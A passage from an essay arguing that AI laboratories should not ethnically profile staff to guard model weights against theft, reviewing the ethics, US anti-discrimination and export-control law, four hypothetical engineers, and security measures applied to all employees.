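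The strongest argument for profiling is that a single theft could do enormous damage. If a stolen model could help a government build weapons, even a tiny reduction in the chance of theft might be worth a great deal. That is a good reason to spend heavily on security, but a weaker one for profiling, because controls on all employees also stop thieves from other countries and become more valuable as the stakes rise.

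### Whether the benefit outweighs the wrong

Profiling burdens people for what others of the same origin have done. Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser gave the best-known defense of it in a 2004 article about police stops. They argued that much of the resentment people feel when police stop them comes from racism in society generally. Ending the stops would leave most of that racism in place, so in their view profiling itself may add only a modest harm, which a large enough reduction in crime could justify.

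This argument is more convincing for a brief stop than for employment. Keeping an engineer off her company's most important project changes her career, and colleagues may infer that the company has a specific reason to distrust her. In a survey cited by NextShark, one in five American adults thought that Chinese Americans were a threat to society, and a laboratory that profiled its staff would seem to confirm this belief.

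The benefit of ethnic profiling is uncertain and perhaps negative, and other measures could protect the same secrets. This makes profiling harder to justify than some unfairness that prevents a likely catastrophe, which many people would accept. An employer could justify profiling only if it had good evidence that the other measures were insufficient and that considering origin would add to the protection they give. PERSEREC's data do not provide good evidence of either.

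### What American law allows

Most ethnic profiling by employers is also illegal. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court said that national origin includes the country a person's ancestors came from. Title VII covers assignments and other working conditions as well as hiring and firing. Since *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), an employee who challenges a transfer has to show only that it caused some harm, not that the harm was significant. Taking a Chinese-born engineer off a project because of her birthplace would probably meet that test.

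Title VII has a national-security exception. An employer may refuse to hire someone who has not met a security requirement that a federal statute or executive order imposes for the job. The requirement is typically a clearance for work on a government contract. The exception doesn't cover rules a company invents, no matter how serious its concern about foreign spies.

Clearance decisions depend mainly on a person's ties and conduct. Herbig notes that three of the 13 clearance guidelines deal with foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities. A 1995 executive order forbids discrimination by national origin in decisions about access to classified information. But applicants have little chance of enforcing this in court, because judges are very reluctant to review the reasons for denying a clearance.

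An employer might instead argue that a certain national origin is a genuine qualification for the job, which Title VII permits in rare cases. In *Western Air Lines v. Criswell* (1985), the Supreme Court considered a similar defense for age limits. It required the employer to show either that nearly everyone in the excluded group would be unable to do the job safely or that judging people individually was impractical. A laboratory could hardly meet the first test, since nearly all employees of any origin are innocent of spying, and would have difficulty meeting the second, since its access logs help it judge employees individually.

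A separate law, the Immigration and Nationality Act, restricts discrimination by citizenship in hiring and firing. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most people who recently became permanent residents. People on temporary work visas are not covered, so a company can generally decline to hire them because of their immigration status. Even then, Title VII forbids using citizenship as a pretext for discriminating by national origin. A company that hired visa holders from every country except China would take a serious legal risk.

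An employer can face legal trouble over a rule that applies to everyone if the rule excludes far more people of one origin than of others and the employer cannot show a business need for it. In 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but employees can still sue. A laboratory therefore needs a security reason for each question it asks about foreign ties.

Companies that ask about citizenship usually cite export controls. Under the Commerce Department's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, so the company may need a license first. But the rules treat permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum like citizens, and they do not distinguish between naturalized and native-born Americans. They also exclude published research.

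A laboratory has to find out which of its technologies are export-controlled and which employees need a license to see them. It doesn't have to hire only citizens or ask employees who are citizens where they were born. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of using export compliance to discriminate against non-citizens, including permanent residents.

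In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Some chip technology has remained controlled throughout. A company that assumed everything it made required a license would exclude people from work that the law lets them do.

### Four employees

Suppose a laboratory employs these four engineers, all with access to valuable secrets:

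| Engineer | Background | Relevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | Born in Ohio, no relatives abroad | Has a paid contract with a chip institute in Shenzhen and did not report it, as company rules require |
| Grace | Born in California, grandparents from Guangdong | Has no foreign ties |
| Lin | Born in Chengdu, US citizen since 2016 | Has parents in Chengdu and has told the company about them |
| Jun | Chinese citizen on a temporary work visa | Is about to join a project that uses controlled chip technology |

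A profile based on Chinese ancestry would flag Grace, Lin and Jun. The only person who has broken a rule is Mark.

The company should find out what Mark did for the institute and check what he has copied. It might suspend his access meanwhile. He may only have wanted extra income, and Lieber's case shows that someone can hide a contract without stealing secrets. But Mark has created a conflict of interest and concealed it, which would justify an inquiry whatever his background.

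Grace's ancestry gives the company no reason to do anything. Subjecting her to extra checks because of it would clearly be profiling, and probably illegal.

Lin is the hardest case because Chinese officials could threaten her parents. This puts her in danger, and may also make her a danger to her employer. But millions of immigrants have parents abroad, so having them is weak evidence that she would steal. A sensible employer would tell her whom to call if anyone approached her family, and leave her access unchanged. An employer that believed relatives in China made a particular job too risky would have to apply the same rule to Mark if he married someone with parents in Chengdu. Even then, the rule would mostly affect Chinese immigrants, and the company would need strong evidence that ordinary access controls were not enough.

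Jun's citizenship matters because of the export rules. The company should apply for a license if he needs one and keep him away from the controlled technology until it arrives. If he became a permanent resident, the restriction would end. The company should tell his manager that the restriction doesn't imply he is disloyal.

### Measures for all staff

A laboratory can reduce the risk of theft without deciding which nationalities to distrust. The most useful step is to limit what any one person can take. Few employees need to copy a model's weights, and the laboratory can require a second person to approve each transfer. It can also block uploads to personal accounts and investigate unusual copying. Linwei Ding got Google's documents out through a notes application, so the controls have to cover ordinary office software as well as the servers that hold models. These controls would work equally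 well against an employee who wanted to help Israel, a rival company or the US government.

It makes sense to audit people more often when they have more valuable access. Someone who can download model weights deserves more attention than someone who designs advertisements. For people with the same access, we lack good evidence about who poses more risk, which favors checking them equally.

Disclosure rules can cover the relevant ties. The company could ask everyone about outside jobs, shares in competing firms, applications for foreign government funding, and approaches from people who want confidential information. A question about outside jobs would have covered Ding, who was running another company while he worked at Google. He might have lied, but a false answer gives an employer a specific reason to act. The questions need to be clear and honest mistakes easy to correct, or the company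 will repeat the China Initiative's error of treating paperwork mistakes as signs of espionage.

An employee under foreign pressure needs to be able to report it without expecting to lose her job. The laboratory could provide a confidential contact, an independent lawyer and help in approaching the authorities. It might have to move her temporarily to other work, but it should preserve her pay and set a date for reviewing the move. Fear of investigation could stop employees from reporting such threats. If 72% of a group feel unsafe, as in Xie and colleagues' survey, an employer has to earn their trust before it can expect many reports.

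Personal crises deserve attention too. In her 2008 report, Herbig found that 57 of 173 spies (33%) went through at least one crisis in the six to eight months before they tried to spy. She counted happy events as well as painful ones, including divorces, deaths, new relationships and radical changes in behavior. The true share may be higher, because public sources often lacked this information.

However, Herbig had no comparison group of non-spies. If 20% of ordinary employees go through such a crisis in any eight-month period, crises were only about 1.7 times as common among the spies, and almost everyone in a crisis is innocent. A divorce is therefore about as poor a reason to suspect someone as a foreign birthplace.

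Employers have good reason to offer help to employees who need it. Some writers on espionage think timely support might have prevented some of the crimes, although nobody has tested this. Counseling, leave and emergency loans would be worth providing anyway, since they also help employees who would never have stolen anything. The people who run these services should be separate from the security team and pass on only specific threats or evidence of theft. Otherwise the employees who most need help will have a reason to avoid it.
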